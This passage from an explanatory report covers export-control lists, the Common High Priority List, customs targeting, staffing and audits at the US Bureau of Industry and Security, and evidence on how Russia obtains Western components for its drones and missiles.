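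Canada also controls the technology required to develop or produce a listed item, even if someone uses that technology for an unlisted one. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. The list therefore probably does not cover an AI model's explanation of published machining methods, but a manufacturer's confidential production data could need a permit.

The EU's 2026 update added controls on a type of rotary encoder, a device that measures the angle a shaft has turned, and on 3D-printing equipment for energetic materials such as explosives and propellants. Encoders are common in robots and factory equipment, so the new entry will matter to many exporters who do not think of themselves as part of the arms trade.

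Bearings let a shaft turn with little friction, and almost every machine with moving parts has some. Category 2 covers the most precise ones, defined by their tolerance, which is the largest permitted departure from the intended size and shape. Bearings built to run very quietly belong on the munitions list, because warships and submarines need them to avoid detection. Other bearings go into cars, fans and farm machinery. A customs officer can't judge a steel ring's tolerance by eye, so has to rely on the manufacturer's documents to determine whether it needs a licence.

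Navigation sensors track a vehicle's position and motion. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and an inertial measurement unit combines the two. Small errors add up over a journey, so the thresholds in Category 7 depend largely on how fast a sensor's readings drift from the true values. Airliners and survey ships need sensors with very little drift, while phones and toy drones contain much simpler ones that cost a tiny fraction as much.

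Export-control officials long regarded small commercial sensors and antennas as low-risk goods, but Conflict Armament Research found that they are key components of the missiles and drones it examined in Ukraine. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers complete drones with a range of 300 km or more. The Shahed 136, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia makes and launches in large numbers, reportedly flies up to 2,000 km, yet a preliminary analysis found that very few of its components met the regime's threshold. An exporter would therefore need a licence for the finished drone, but the missile controls would not apply to most of its parts if they were sold separately.

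Some controls on aircraft parts apply to a single country. The UK has restricted aircraft components for Iran since the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. The entry includes navigation equipment, propellers and recovery systems for drones, but not general-purpose electronics. According to Conflict Armament Research and Hayes, companies that never sell to Iran often treat these goods as uncontrolled, which is lawful as long as they do not export there. When the goods change hands, the next owner may have no record of the control and can plausibly claim not to have known about it. Germany has a comparable national rule that bars companies from exporting certain drone engines to some countries.

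### The Common High Priority List

Conflict Armament Research has found that Russian missiles and drones depend heavily on commercial components used in many different products. It has found no evidence that directly supports the claim, made by US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo at a Senate hearing in May 2022, that Russian forces were taking chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators to repair weapons. The traditional lists were a poor guide to these commercial components, so Western governments and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List. The European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) describes the items on it as prohibited goods used in Russian military systems found on the battlefield, or critical to making or using those systems.

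Unlike the lists in the previous sections, this list has no technical thresholds, only 50 tariff codes, which makes it easy for a bank, a shipping company or a customs officer to use. The official US text, the *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sorts the codes into four tiers, two of which are divided into two parts.

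| Tier | Codes | What the codes cover | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, such as processors, memory chips and amplifiers | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia makes few and the world has few manufacturers |
| 2 | 5 | Communications and radio-navigation equipment, some capacitors and other electrical parts | Russia may make some but prefers goods from the US and its partners |
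| 3.A | 16 | Power converters, transistors, diodes, connectors, antennas and cameras | Found in Russian weapons; available from more suppliers |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, aircraft and drone parts, optical devices and navigation instruments | Mechanical and other components of Russian weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Chipmaking machines, circuit boards and electronic test equipment | Needed to make and test electronics |
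| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed to make weapon parts |

Most power electronics are in Tier 3.A. Precision components are spread over several tiers, with bearings and most navigation instruments in 3.B and machine tools in 4.B. No code on the list is specifically for complete lasers. BIS also names the control-list entries that can cover goods under the 50 codes, and the main laser entry is not among them. This is probably because the list reflects the missiles and drones that Russia fires at Ukraine, which do not need high-energy lasers. The ordinary dual-use list would be a bigger obstacle to someone who wanted to build a laser weapon.

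The tiers rank goods by how hard they are for Russia to replace, not by how much a weapon needs them. A missile needs a working power supply as much as a working processor, but transistors are in a lower tier because many more companies make them, so officials expect less from trying to cut them off.

Conflict Armament Research compared the list's 50 codes with the components it had documented in three types of weapon: the Kh-69 cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile of the KN-23 or KN-24 type, and Shahed-pattern drones. Fewer than 10% of the sampled components fell outside the list. Tier 1 alone accounted for about 40% of the components from the Kh-69 and more than 25% of those from the drones.

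The result suggests that the governments chose the right categories, but a close match was to be expected because they compiled the list partly from parts recovered in Ukraine. The North Korean missile is a better test because the list was meant for Russian production. But some codes are so broad that even this missile's parts were likely to match them. One covers integrated circuits in general, and another covers semiconductor devices that no other code describes.

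The investigators could also count only the parts that survived an explosion and that they could access. On one of the North Korean missiles they identified more than 290 components, mostly from the navigation system. Such a sample leaves out much of the engine, the airframe and the warhead, and it counts a cheap diode the same as an expensive processor. It is good evidence about the electronics of three weapons, but it can't show that the list covers 90% of everything a weapons factory has to buy.

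### Why coverage does not stop supply

The Common High Priority List is a warning to companies and officials about goods that often end up in Russia. Being listed does not by itself mean that an item needs a licence or that selling it is an offence. The legal restrictions come from sanctions and control lists that already cover these categories, so selling a part to a Russian buyer may be illegal while selling the same part to a customer in another country is lawful.

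BIS notes that the 50 codes also cover a mix of EAR99 products and sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. The exporter therefore has to do most of the work of identifying which goods deserve attention.

The governments hope to give exporters a stronger reason to make careful checks. These checks cost money, and a company that sells a few inexpensive chips to each of many customers has little reason to pay for them. If it knows that officials are watching a particular code, the risk of prosecution may outweigh the profit from a small order. British authorities have used the list this way, asking exporters to show that they had made proper checks and mentioning possible prosecution under the Russia sanctions. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes call this a back-door route to enforcement, but note that an exporter may have a defence if it had no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

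A larger problem is that many of the goods, perhaps most of the less advanced ones, come from countries that do not apply the list. The same report treats this as the list's greatest limitation. One Shahed that came down in Ukraine on 22 April 2023 contained a power converter that a China-based company had made little more than three months earlier, between 9 and 15 January. If the company sold the converter locally, customs officers in Europe and the United States had no chance to stop it.

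American rules cover some goods made abroad, for example when a foreign factory uses US technology. BIS applies the most comprehensive of these controls to Tiers 1 and 2, the nine codes for chips and related electronics. Most power electronics and precision components are in the lower tiers. Even for the top tiers, the controls depend on foreign manufacturers knowing and obeying an American rule that their own governments may not want to enforce.

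Parts from participating countries can also be diverted, because manufacturers lose track of them after selling them to distributors. In January 2025 Conflict Armament Research asked an EU-based company about a signal relay found in a North Korean missile. The company replied that it made the relay in large numbers, without serial numbers, for many civilian industries, and that it could not trace sales beyond its distributors, including online sales.

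The Common High Priority List is also specific to Russia. Companies use it to look for signs that goods are headed there, so they have much less reason to hesitate over a buyer with no apparent link to the country.

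## How many illicit shipments can customs find?

Nobody knows what share of illicit shipments customs finds, because seizure records count only the ones officers caught. Officers open very little of the cargo, so how much they find depends mostly on how well they choose which boxes to open and whether they can recognise a controlled part.

### How officers choose a shipment

Customs services use declarations, trade data and intelligence to choose which shipments to examine, a practice called risk targeting. Declarations are the easiest place to start because exporters already have to file them and a computer can compare thousands at a time. Declarations may reveal a mismatch, such as a furniture wholesaler ordering gyroscopes, but an illicit order placed through an electronics trader can look just like the trader's other business.

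Hong Kong has published two recent examples of targeting. On 28 July 2026, Hong Kong Customs used a risk assessment to pick out a private car leaving through the Shenzhen Bay crossing, and found about 225,000 suspected smuggled chips worth about HK$6.25 million, or less than US$4 each. The month before, it had combined risk assessment with intelligence to select two containers bound for Kenya. Agencies have good reason not to publish the details that raised an alarm, but without those details it is hard for outsiders to judge how much data and informants each contributed.

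A tip can save officers most of the searching. Malaysian officers inspected a container at Port Klang in September 2025 because Saudi Arabia's narcotics agency had sent them information, according to Bernama's *Drug Smuggling Attempts Worth RM6.65 Mln Foiled* (2025). For a weapon component, the most useful tip would name the real customer, whom officers cannot identify by inspecting the contents of the box.

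Scanning works best when illicit goods look different from the declared ones. Bernama's *KL Customs Thwarts Smuggling Of Agri-Drones, Liquor, Cannabis Buds* reports that officers at Kuala Lumpur airport's mail centre found about 10 kg of cannabis in a parcel after a scan showed organic material. A scan might also show electronics in a box declared as clothes, but it rarely helps officers tell a controlled part from an uncontrolled one.

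An officer who opens the box can count the goods and read their markings. A clear marking leads to the manufacturer's data sheet, which may show within minutes whether export controls cover the part. Without a clear marking, someone would have to measure the part, and a laser's beam can be measured only while the laser is on.

At that point customs needs a specialist. When officers found 20 agricultural drones in a container at another Port Klang terminal, they inspected the cargo with Malaysia's standards and industrial research institute, according to The Sun's *KL Customs thwarts smuggling of agri-drones, liquor, cannabis buds*. A drone is much easier to recognise than one of its sensors. Specialists are also scarce, and the cargo has to wait for them.

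### An invented example with 100,000 consignments

A hypothetical example shows why so much depends on which shipments customs chooses to inspect. Suppose 100,000 shipments pass through a port in a month and 10 are illicit. A computer screening system flags 80% of the illicit shipments and only 1% of the lawful ones.

It catches 8 of the 10 illicit consignments, but it also flags 1% of the 99,990 lawful ones, or about 1,000. Only 1 in 126 of the roughly 1,008 flagged consignments is therefore illicit. The officers have time to examine 200. If they pick at random from the flagged consignments, they can expect to find 200 × 8 ÷ 1,008, or about 1.6 illicit ones. In roughly one month out of six, they would find none.

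Even so, the screen is very useful. Without it, 200 random examinations a month would find 0.02 illicit consignments, or about one every four years. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the average number found.

| Invented case | Illicit consignments found |
|---|---|
| No screen, 200 random examinations | 0.02 |
| Screen flags 80% of illicit and 1% of lawful consignments | 1.6 |
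| Same screen, but officers recognise only half the illicit goods they open | 0.8 |
| Screen flags all 10 illicit consignments | 2.0 |
| Screen flags 0.5% of lawful consignments instead of 1% | 3.1 |
| Officers examine 400 flagged consignments instead of 200 | 3.2 |
| A good tip points to 50 consignments, 4 of them illicit | 4.7 |

Halving the false alarms helps almost as much as doubling the number of examinations. A screen that catches every illicit consignment helps much less, because officers still have to search through 1,000 lawful ones.

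The tip helps most. Officers open all 50 consignments it points to and find 4 illicit ones, then use their other 150 examinations on the remaining flags and find another 0.7 on average. If all 50 turn out to be lawful, they still find about 1.2 that month instead of 1.6. A customs service can therefore follow quite a few bad tips for each good one and still find more illicit shipments than it would by ignoring tips.

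The 80% figure is generous for the kind of parts in Matt Smith's drone. A screen can only flag shipments that look unusual in the data, and a small order of unlisted parts from a regular trader may not. If the screen flagged only 2 of the 10 illicit consignments, 200 examinations would find 0.4 on average. The example also assumes that officers recognize an illicit consignment when they open it, but they often wouldn't if the parts were unlisted.

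### The servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The paperwork listed them as "computer components". The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another, and their re-export required a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs valued them at RM52.9 million, or about US$13 million.

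Officers detained one suspect and called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that customs did not name the chipmaker, the suspected syndicate or the destination.

The three reports also give no reason for the search. It could have followed a tip, a computer flag or a routine check, so the case can't be counted as a success for any one method. If an informant prompted the search, for example, the case is little evidence of how well Malaysia screens declarations.

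Four months later officers found 30 more servers in the same free trade zone, this time declared as "electronic components" and worth RM49.5 million. Customs suspected the same network and linked it to at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June investigation may have helped officers find the October shipment by giving them companies and routes to watch. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that officials had announced no arrests over the second shipment and that no court had yet tested their account of it.

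Malaysian law made the officers' job easier. In July 2025 the government used its catch-all control to regulate high-performance AI chips of US origin. Popular AI explains that the rules set technical thresholds and apply to goods in transit, including in free zones. Anyone moving such chips through the country must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days ahead. An officer who finds them without a notification has grounds to hold them before learning who the customer is.

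The goods were also unusually easy to notice. Each of the 72 servers was worth about US$180,000, about as much as 50,000 of the chips in the Hong Kong car. A server is too large to overlook once someone opens the consignment, and officers can use its maker and model to look up its published specifications. A box of ordinary voltage converters would be much harder to notice.

The seizures don't show how much got through. US prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that one smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is more than six times the value of the two Malaysian airport shipments, but it is an allegation about one network, so it doesn't show the total either.

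### Staff and money at the US export-control bureau

Customs officers at American ports depend on other agencies for much of what they know about foreign buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security processes licence applications, visits foreign customers, investigates violations and advises businesses. According to the bureau's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, one of its offices answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in a year.

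BIS does all this with a small staff. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that BIS had 585 funded posts in the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of them vacant. The figure of 587 employees that circulates for that year is therefore close to the number of posts, but about 50 higher than the number of staff. More than 100 of the posts went to a new office that protects American communications networks and supply chains and has little to do with export controls.

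| Measure | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in licensing and rule-making | 217 | 218 | +0.5% |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Posts in enforcement | 171 | 247 | +44% |
| Checks on foreign customers | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Detentions, seizures, warning letters and charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

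The staff figures in the second column are for 2024 and the workload figures are for 2023. Enforcement posts have grown roughly as fast as customer checks, while licensing handles about 50% more applications with almost the same number of staff. The bottom row is the closest GAO's data comes to a count of what enforcement catches, but it combines seizures with warning letters and temporary detentions, so it doesn't give the number of illicit shipments.

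GAO reports that BIS's budget grew by $97 million, or 104%, between 2013 and 2024. That implies a budget of about $190 million in 2024, less than the $222 million often given for that year. For 2026, BIS asked Congress for another $132 million, partly to hire almost 200 enforcement agents and 18 officers to monitor customers abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

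Morrison Foerster reports that Congress increased the BIS budget by 23% and set aside several million dollars of that budget for semiconductor enforcement. If the 2025 budget was close to the 2024 one, the increase was about $44 million, a third of what BIS had requested.

It is hard to say whether that is enough. BIS last drew up a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and dropped it from its budget requests after 2017. It told GAO that it had since used a model to work out how many people it needed, but did not give GAO the model. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to prepare a new long-term plan.

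### Spreadsheets and crashing databases

More inspectors would help less if BIS sent them to the wrong places. Soon after the US chip controls of October 2022, the Washington think tank CSIS wrote *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, which called the bureau's technology "dreadful" and blamed decades of underinvestment. Current and former staff told CSIS that the main trade databases crashed routinely. Analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel.

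CSIS gives the example of an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" that shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. A system that joined the two records could flag the company automatically, whereas an analyst searching each database separately might never see the connection. In the invented port, such a link would be as useful as a good tip.

CSIS estimated that better software could make analysts five to ten times as productive, and proposed spending $25 million a year on it for five years. It also proposed $18.4 million a year for 48 more enforcement posts. Analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than agents could visit, so faster analysis alone would have lengthened the queue. With $1.2 million for secure offices, the total came to $44.6 million a year, about the size of the increase for 2026.

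CSIS was arguing for more money, and much of its evidence came from interviews with people who had reason to want better tools, but a later audit supports its account. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found that specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. Their system couldn't combine data from several sources or flag shipments with warning signs.

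The specialists also searched in different ways. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. Most did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guide, and none had carried out a risk assessment for their region. They kept no record of why they had selected a shipment, so BIS can't learn from its results which warning signs are worth following.

### Visits to foreign customers

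The audit concerned end-use checks, in which a US official visits the foreign buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have shipped. A visit can show things a port inspection can't, such as whether the company exists and still has the goods. But when the visit comes after shipment, the goods may already have gone to someone else.

BIS checks less than 1% of exported items this way each year. This figure covers visits abroad and doesn't measure how many boxes customs opens at American ports. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General concluded that such a low rate gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. That conclusion is reasonable, but a few visits could still be worthwhile if BIS chose them well and used what it learned.

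Over the two years, officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable and 38 (about 6%) unfavourable. An unfavourable rating means that they saw signs of diversion or another violation. They could not complete the other 94, for example because they couldn't find the business or the company refused to cooperate. The 6% figure can't be used to estimate how common violations are in ordinary trade, since BIS had tried to pick risky customers.

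Unfavourable ratings rose from 2 out of 174 checks in the first year to 36 out of 502 in the second. BIS may have become better at choosing what to check, or more goods may have been diverted after the new controls on Russia. It is impossible to tell because there is no record of how the specialists chose.

Each failed check should make the next suspicious shipment easier to find. BIS is supposed to put the companies involved on an internal watch list within days, so that any later licence application from them gets extra scrutiny. Of the 94 checks that officers couldn't complete, only 26 led to a timely entry. Another 15 led to no entry, and one entry took 706 days. BIS blamed its workload after the new sanctions on Russia.

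Some of these problems may have eased since 2023, and BIS agreed with four of the auditors' six recommendations. But earlier auditors had reported inconsistent selection methods and poor records in 2020, and the guides BIS wrote in response explained only how to enter data. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General published a second report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), on exports to China and Hong Kong. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), a notice from the law firm Parker Poe, says the report found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks after shipment.

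Checks sometimes contribute to a prosecution. ALX Solutions, a California company, failed a check in Singapore, and in August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with using the company to export AI chips illegally. Morrison Foerster reports that, according to the charges, the exports had gone on for almost three years by then. Investigations are also slow, usually taking four to five years per case. BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 cases about Russia and Belarus that it opened in the two years the first audit covered.

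BIS prioritizes sensitive dual-use items, emerging technologies and destinations such as Russia. That is a sensible use of a few hundred people, but it makes them unlikely to notice a small order of unlisted parts for a home-designed weapon.

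## Did controls reduce Russia's supply of weapon components?

Russia has been the main target of new export controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A coalition that includes the EU, the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of the electronics, machine tools and other goods that Russian weapons factories need. By January 2024, Russia faced more than 16,000 restrictions of all kinds, more than any other country, according to a CSIS count cited by Conflict Armament Research and Hayes.

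Russia is the most thorough recent test of whether controls can keep parts out of weapons. The coalition's direct sales to Russia collapsed, but Russia replaced much of what it lost through China and Hong Kong. It paid more for some goods, and it has probably imported more microelectronics than it did before the war.

### How much Russia imports

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers have to rely on the exports to Russia that other countries report. KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, began compiling these figures every quarter in 2026 for the 50 tariff codes on the Common High Priority List. The second edition of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) combines data from the United Nations trade database with figures from Chinese and Taiwanese customs.

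They estimate that these sources cover 97–98% of Russia's imports. They have no data from the United Arab Emirates and only partial data from Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Some countries also have a reason to hide sales to Russia, because their companies could face sanctions. The coverage estimate can't account for goods that a country leaves out of its reports.

In the reported figures, the coalition's sales to Russia fell almost immediately after the invasion. The declines were steep for Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, which had been the coalition's largest sellers. South Korea and Taiwan kept selling meaningful amounts until early 2023. Russia's total imports of priority goods fell by more than half in value and stayed low for a long period, while China's share of them rose from about 25–30% to 75–85%.

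In 2021, Russia bought static converters, a category of power electronics, about equally from China and from coalition countries. By 2025, China accounted for 95% of reported static converter exports to Russia.

A larger share for China doesn't always mean that it replaced the supply Russia lost. In parts for transmitters, radars and displays, China's share rose from 39% to 81%, yet the value of Chinese sales fell by more than half. Total imports in that category must therefore have fallen by more than three-quarters. For processors and other integrated circuits, Hong Kong took the coalition's place. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Russia still buys mostly coalition-made chips, but from sellers in Hong Kong.

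The third edition cast doubt on the headline figure. KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026) compared the official statistics with records of individual import transactions. Hong Kong's reported sales of priority goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the transaction records suggested that its real sales had roughly doubled.

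With those records included, Russia's imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level before declining in 2024. China's share drops to about 50–70%. The gap between official and estimated trade is $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, but less than $1 billion for the coalition countries. Almost all of China's gap is in Tier 1, the microelectronics that governments most wanted to keep from Russia. Tier 1 is also the only tier whose estimated imports have consistently exceeded the pre-war level.

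An earlier KSE study that also used transaction records had similar findings. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, the study found that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level, while imports of other components were down by almost 29%. The fall of more than half is therefore best read as a fall in reported trade, and is weak evidence of how many chips reached Russia.

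All these comparisons use the pre-war level, but Russia's arms industry has grown enormously since then, so Russia could import as much as in 2021 and still have less than its weapons factories wanted. But many of the 50 codes also cover civilian goods, such as telephone network equipment. If civilian companies bore most of the shortage, total imports could fall sharply while weapons factories got everything they ordered.

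Higher prices complicate the comparison further, since most of the figures are in dollars. If Russia spends as much as before but pays 50% more for each part, it receives a third fewer parts. For this reason, the first edition of KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) suggested that imports had probably fallen further in volume than in value.

### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock also measured the price premium, which is how much more Russia pays than other buyers. At a premium of 300%, a part that costs other customers $100 costs a Russian buyer $400.

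The premium Russia paid for priority goods from China reached about 300% in 2025. Russia was already paying a premium in 2021, before the new controls. Apart from a brief spike when the sanctions began, the premium didn't grow until 2023, when Chinese sales to Russia increased greatly and the premium quickly doubled. It was lowest for the top two tiers of priority goods, which cover chips and communications equipment.

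When the two researchers compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with the average world price, the premium was below 50% for most of the war. The 300% premium is much higher, even though China is Russia's main supplier, because it compares Russia with China's other customers rather than with all buyers worldwide.

Suppose China sells a type of converter to most customers for $100 and to Russia for $400, while the world average is $300 because the same tariff code includes expensive German and Japanese models. Russia would pay 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the average buyer. Russia's other suppliers also lower its overall markup. They charged Russia less than the world price for Tier 2 goods and only slightly more for Tier 3.A, which includes most power electronics.

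The higher figure is a good indication of Russia's weak bargaining position with China, while the lower one is closer to the extra cost of its imports overall. Neither is based on a comparison of identical products. If Russian factories order heavy-duty converters and other customers mostly buy cheaper ones, Russia will appear to pay a premium even if the seller charges every customer the same price for the same converter.

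The results also depend on technical choices. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated a monthly price per item for each type of good. They capped extreme prices, then weighted the results by quantity, so cheap goods that sell in large numbers count heavily. They used only records with an item count, which make up about 76% of the trade by value. They don't claim that the controls caused the premium, or that the results are statistically significant. The overall premium seems to have declined in recent months, and they haven't yet explained why.

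A study by the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies avoids one of these problems by using price changes. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by an average of 87% for Russia and 9% for other countries. Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72% relative to those for other buyers.

This suggests that much of the 300% premium predates the controls. If Russia's prices rose by 72% relative to other buyers' and ended up four times as high, they started about 2.3 times as high. The two studies cover different goods and years, so this calculation is rough. But the 72% relative increase is probably a better guide than the full premium to what changed after 2021.

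The price premium didn't jump after the United States authorised sanctions in December 2023 on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. The threat of these sanctions may have reduced the quantity traded instead. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia's Access to War-Critical Technology*, credit it with curbing trade through India in 2024.

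### More machine tools, at a high price

Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts make up Tier 4.B, the only tier in which reported imports have grown since the controls began. Before the war, Russia bought most of its machines from coalition countries, which have the world's leading makers, and paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. It then turned to China while expanding its weapons factories, and by 2025 the premium on Chinese machines was near 300%.

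Russia can't easily do without machine tools, has few other places to buy them, and buys too few to influence the price. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more machines, because some of the money may just have gone to the higher prices.

By contrast, The Insider, an investigative news outlet, found in Russian customs records that imports of industrial equipment as a whole fell by about half in 2024. The outlet suggests that Russia may have started making some equipment itself or importing it without declaring it. Industrial equipment is a much broader category than Tier 4.B, so both findings may be right, but the growth in machine-tool imports is less certain than the fall in direct sales from Europe.

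Russian weapons factories also still use many machines made in coalition countries. *Sanctions Circumvention*, a set of slides from June 2026 (Shkurenko, 2026), describes about 1,500 pieces of foreign equipment that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified in Russian military production. Germany, Japan, the United States and Czechia are the largest sources. Russia could have bought many of these machines before the controls began.

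### Foreign parts in recovered drones

Weapons recovered in Ukraine provide a check that doesn't rely on trade statistics. Between 2022 and 2024, Conflict Armament Research documented nearly 2,000 components in 20 Shahed-pattern drones, some made in Iran and some in Russia. Markings identified the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of those carried brands of companies outside both countries. Even if every unidentified part were Russian or Iranian, about 70% of the sample would still be foreign.

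Russian missiles depend less on imported components than Russian drones do. In a larger sample, Russian companies made about a third of the components in ballistic and cruise missiles, five times the proportion in drones. Russia launches many more drones than missiles, so it needs a steady supply of foreign electronics to keep building them.

These samples are good evidence of what the weapons are made of, but they can't show how many Russia could build. If a factory got half as many foreign chips, it might build half as many drones, each with the same share of foreign parts as before.

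US companies account for about 68% of the roughly 5,800 foreign components that Ukrainian intelligence has listed from Russian weapons, according to Shkurenko, but China accounts for about three-quarters of reported exports of priority goods to Russia. Trade statistics measure dollar value and record which country reported the sale, so an American chip shipped from China can appear as a Chinese export. They also cover machine tools and civilian goods that never end up in a weapon.

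Shkurenko attributes about 67% of the imports to producers outside the coalition, up from 55% in 2023. Another 16% are goods made in coalition countries and resold through other countries, and 13% are goods that coalition companies make abroad. This split is approximate because, according to the same slides, public data can't separate Chinese-made goods from Western goods passing through China.

Some Western chips probably enter Russia inside larger assemblies. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes flight computers that contain Western components but are made in China specifically for Alabuga, Russia's largest drone factory. A customs officer looking at the finished computer could reasonably regard it as a Chinese product.

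### The chips from March 2026

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that a Russian drone had contained American chips only a few months old. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) was the original report. Yurchenko had seen a Ukrainian military intelligence file on a Geran-4 (a jet-powered successor to the Shahed) that Ukrainian forces shot down over the Kyiv region on 12 August 2026.

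The wreckage held nearly 100 foreign components, and 12 had markings showing when they were made. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest were timing chips dated January, February and March 2026, with markings consistent with CTS Corporation, a US company. The newest chip went from the factory to a drone over Ukraine in less than six months.

The report is credible, but all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian authorities. Shumlianskyi, writing five days earlier, also had access to an examination of a Geran-4 shot down in August. He gives a similar number of foreign parts, some of them from early 2026. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) repeats the dates from Yurchenko, so it isn't independent confirmation.

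The Kyiv Independent and its partners sent pictures of the parts to the manufacturers. CTS did not reply. Two other companies described their export policies but did not explain how the parts had got into the drone. Nobody outside Ukraine has publicly authenticated the chips, and Conflict Armament Research has found that some branded components in other weapons were counterfeit. Forgery is less likely here because parts from several brands carried plausible recent dates, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

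The markings identify an American company, but the chips may have been made outside the United States. A microcontroller in the same drone carried the brand of a Swiss-based company but had been assembled in Malaysia. Goods like these may never pass through an American or European port.

Other drones have also contained parts made after the invasion. The Kyiv Independent had earlier obtained files on the older Geran-2 that listed components from 2024 and 2025. This makes it hard to argue that Russia is relying on old stocks. However, the newest part in a drone shows only how quick the fastest delivery was. The other 86 or so foreign parts in the Geran-4 had no readable date, and some may have taken years to arrive.

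### Failure, or added cost and delay?

Some analysts conclude from this evidence that the controls failed, because Russia still gets the parts it needs. Others conclude that the controls worked by making the parts more expensive, slower to obtain or worse. Finding foreign parts in a wrecked weapon doesn't show who is right, because both sides would expect to find them.

| Evidence | If the controls failed | If they added cost and delay | What researchers have found |
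|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | Back at or above what factories want | Below what factories want | Microelectronics above the pre-war level; no other tier consistently so |
| Prices | Close to what others pay | A lasting premium | About 300% on Chinese goods, mostly below 50% overall |
| Delivery times | About the same as before 2022 | Longer | Less than six months at the fastest; no pre-war figure |
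| Choice of parts | Same brands as before | More second-choice parts | Varies from one weapon to another |
| Weapons built | As many as without controls | Fewer than without controls | Output has grown; nobody knows what it would have been |

The argument that controls failed is strongest for microelectronics. Imports have recovered most clearly in Tier 1, which was the coalition's highest priority. Weapons production has also grown. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes quote an estimate that Russia built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024. On a single night in October 2025, Russia launched almost 500 drones and more than 50 missiles, according to AFP's *Western parts found in Russian drones, missiles* (2025).

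Conflict Armament Research and Hayes conclude that sanctions mainly moved Russia's buying to countries outside the coalition. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, add that the Russian arms industry held up better than most analysts had expected in 2022 and name China as a key reason. Both accounts fit the trade data well.

The prices favour the second view, and so do some of the Russian factories' choices. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2. UNITED24 Media's *Western-made parts in Russian drones* compared one drone from 2025 with another from 2026 and found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the less critical Western ones. But American brands still make up more than 70% of the foreign components in the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5.

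Russia has had mixed success replacing Western components with its own chips. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that Iskander missiles from 2025 contained fewer European and American parts than those from 2022. He called the Russian-made chips poor but saw no loss of performance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine uncovers 100,000 Western parts inside Russian missiles and drones*. But Militarnyi's *Russia Failed to Achieve Import Substitution for Kinzhal Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia went back to American processors for the Kinzhal missile because its own were inadequate.

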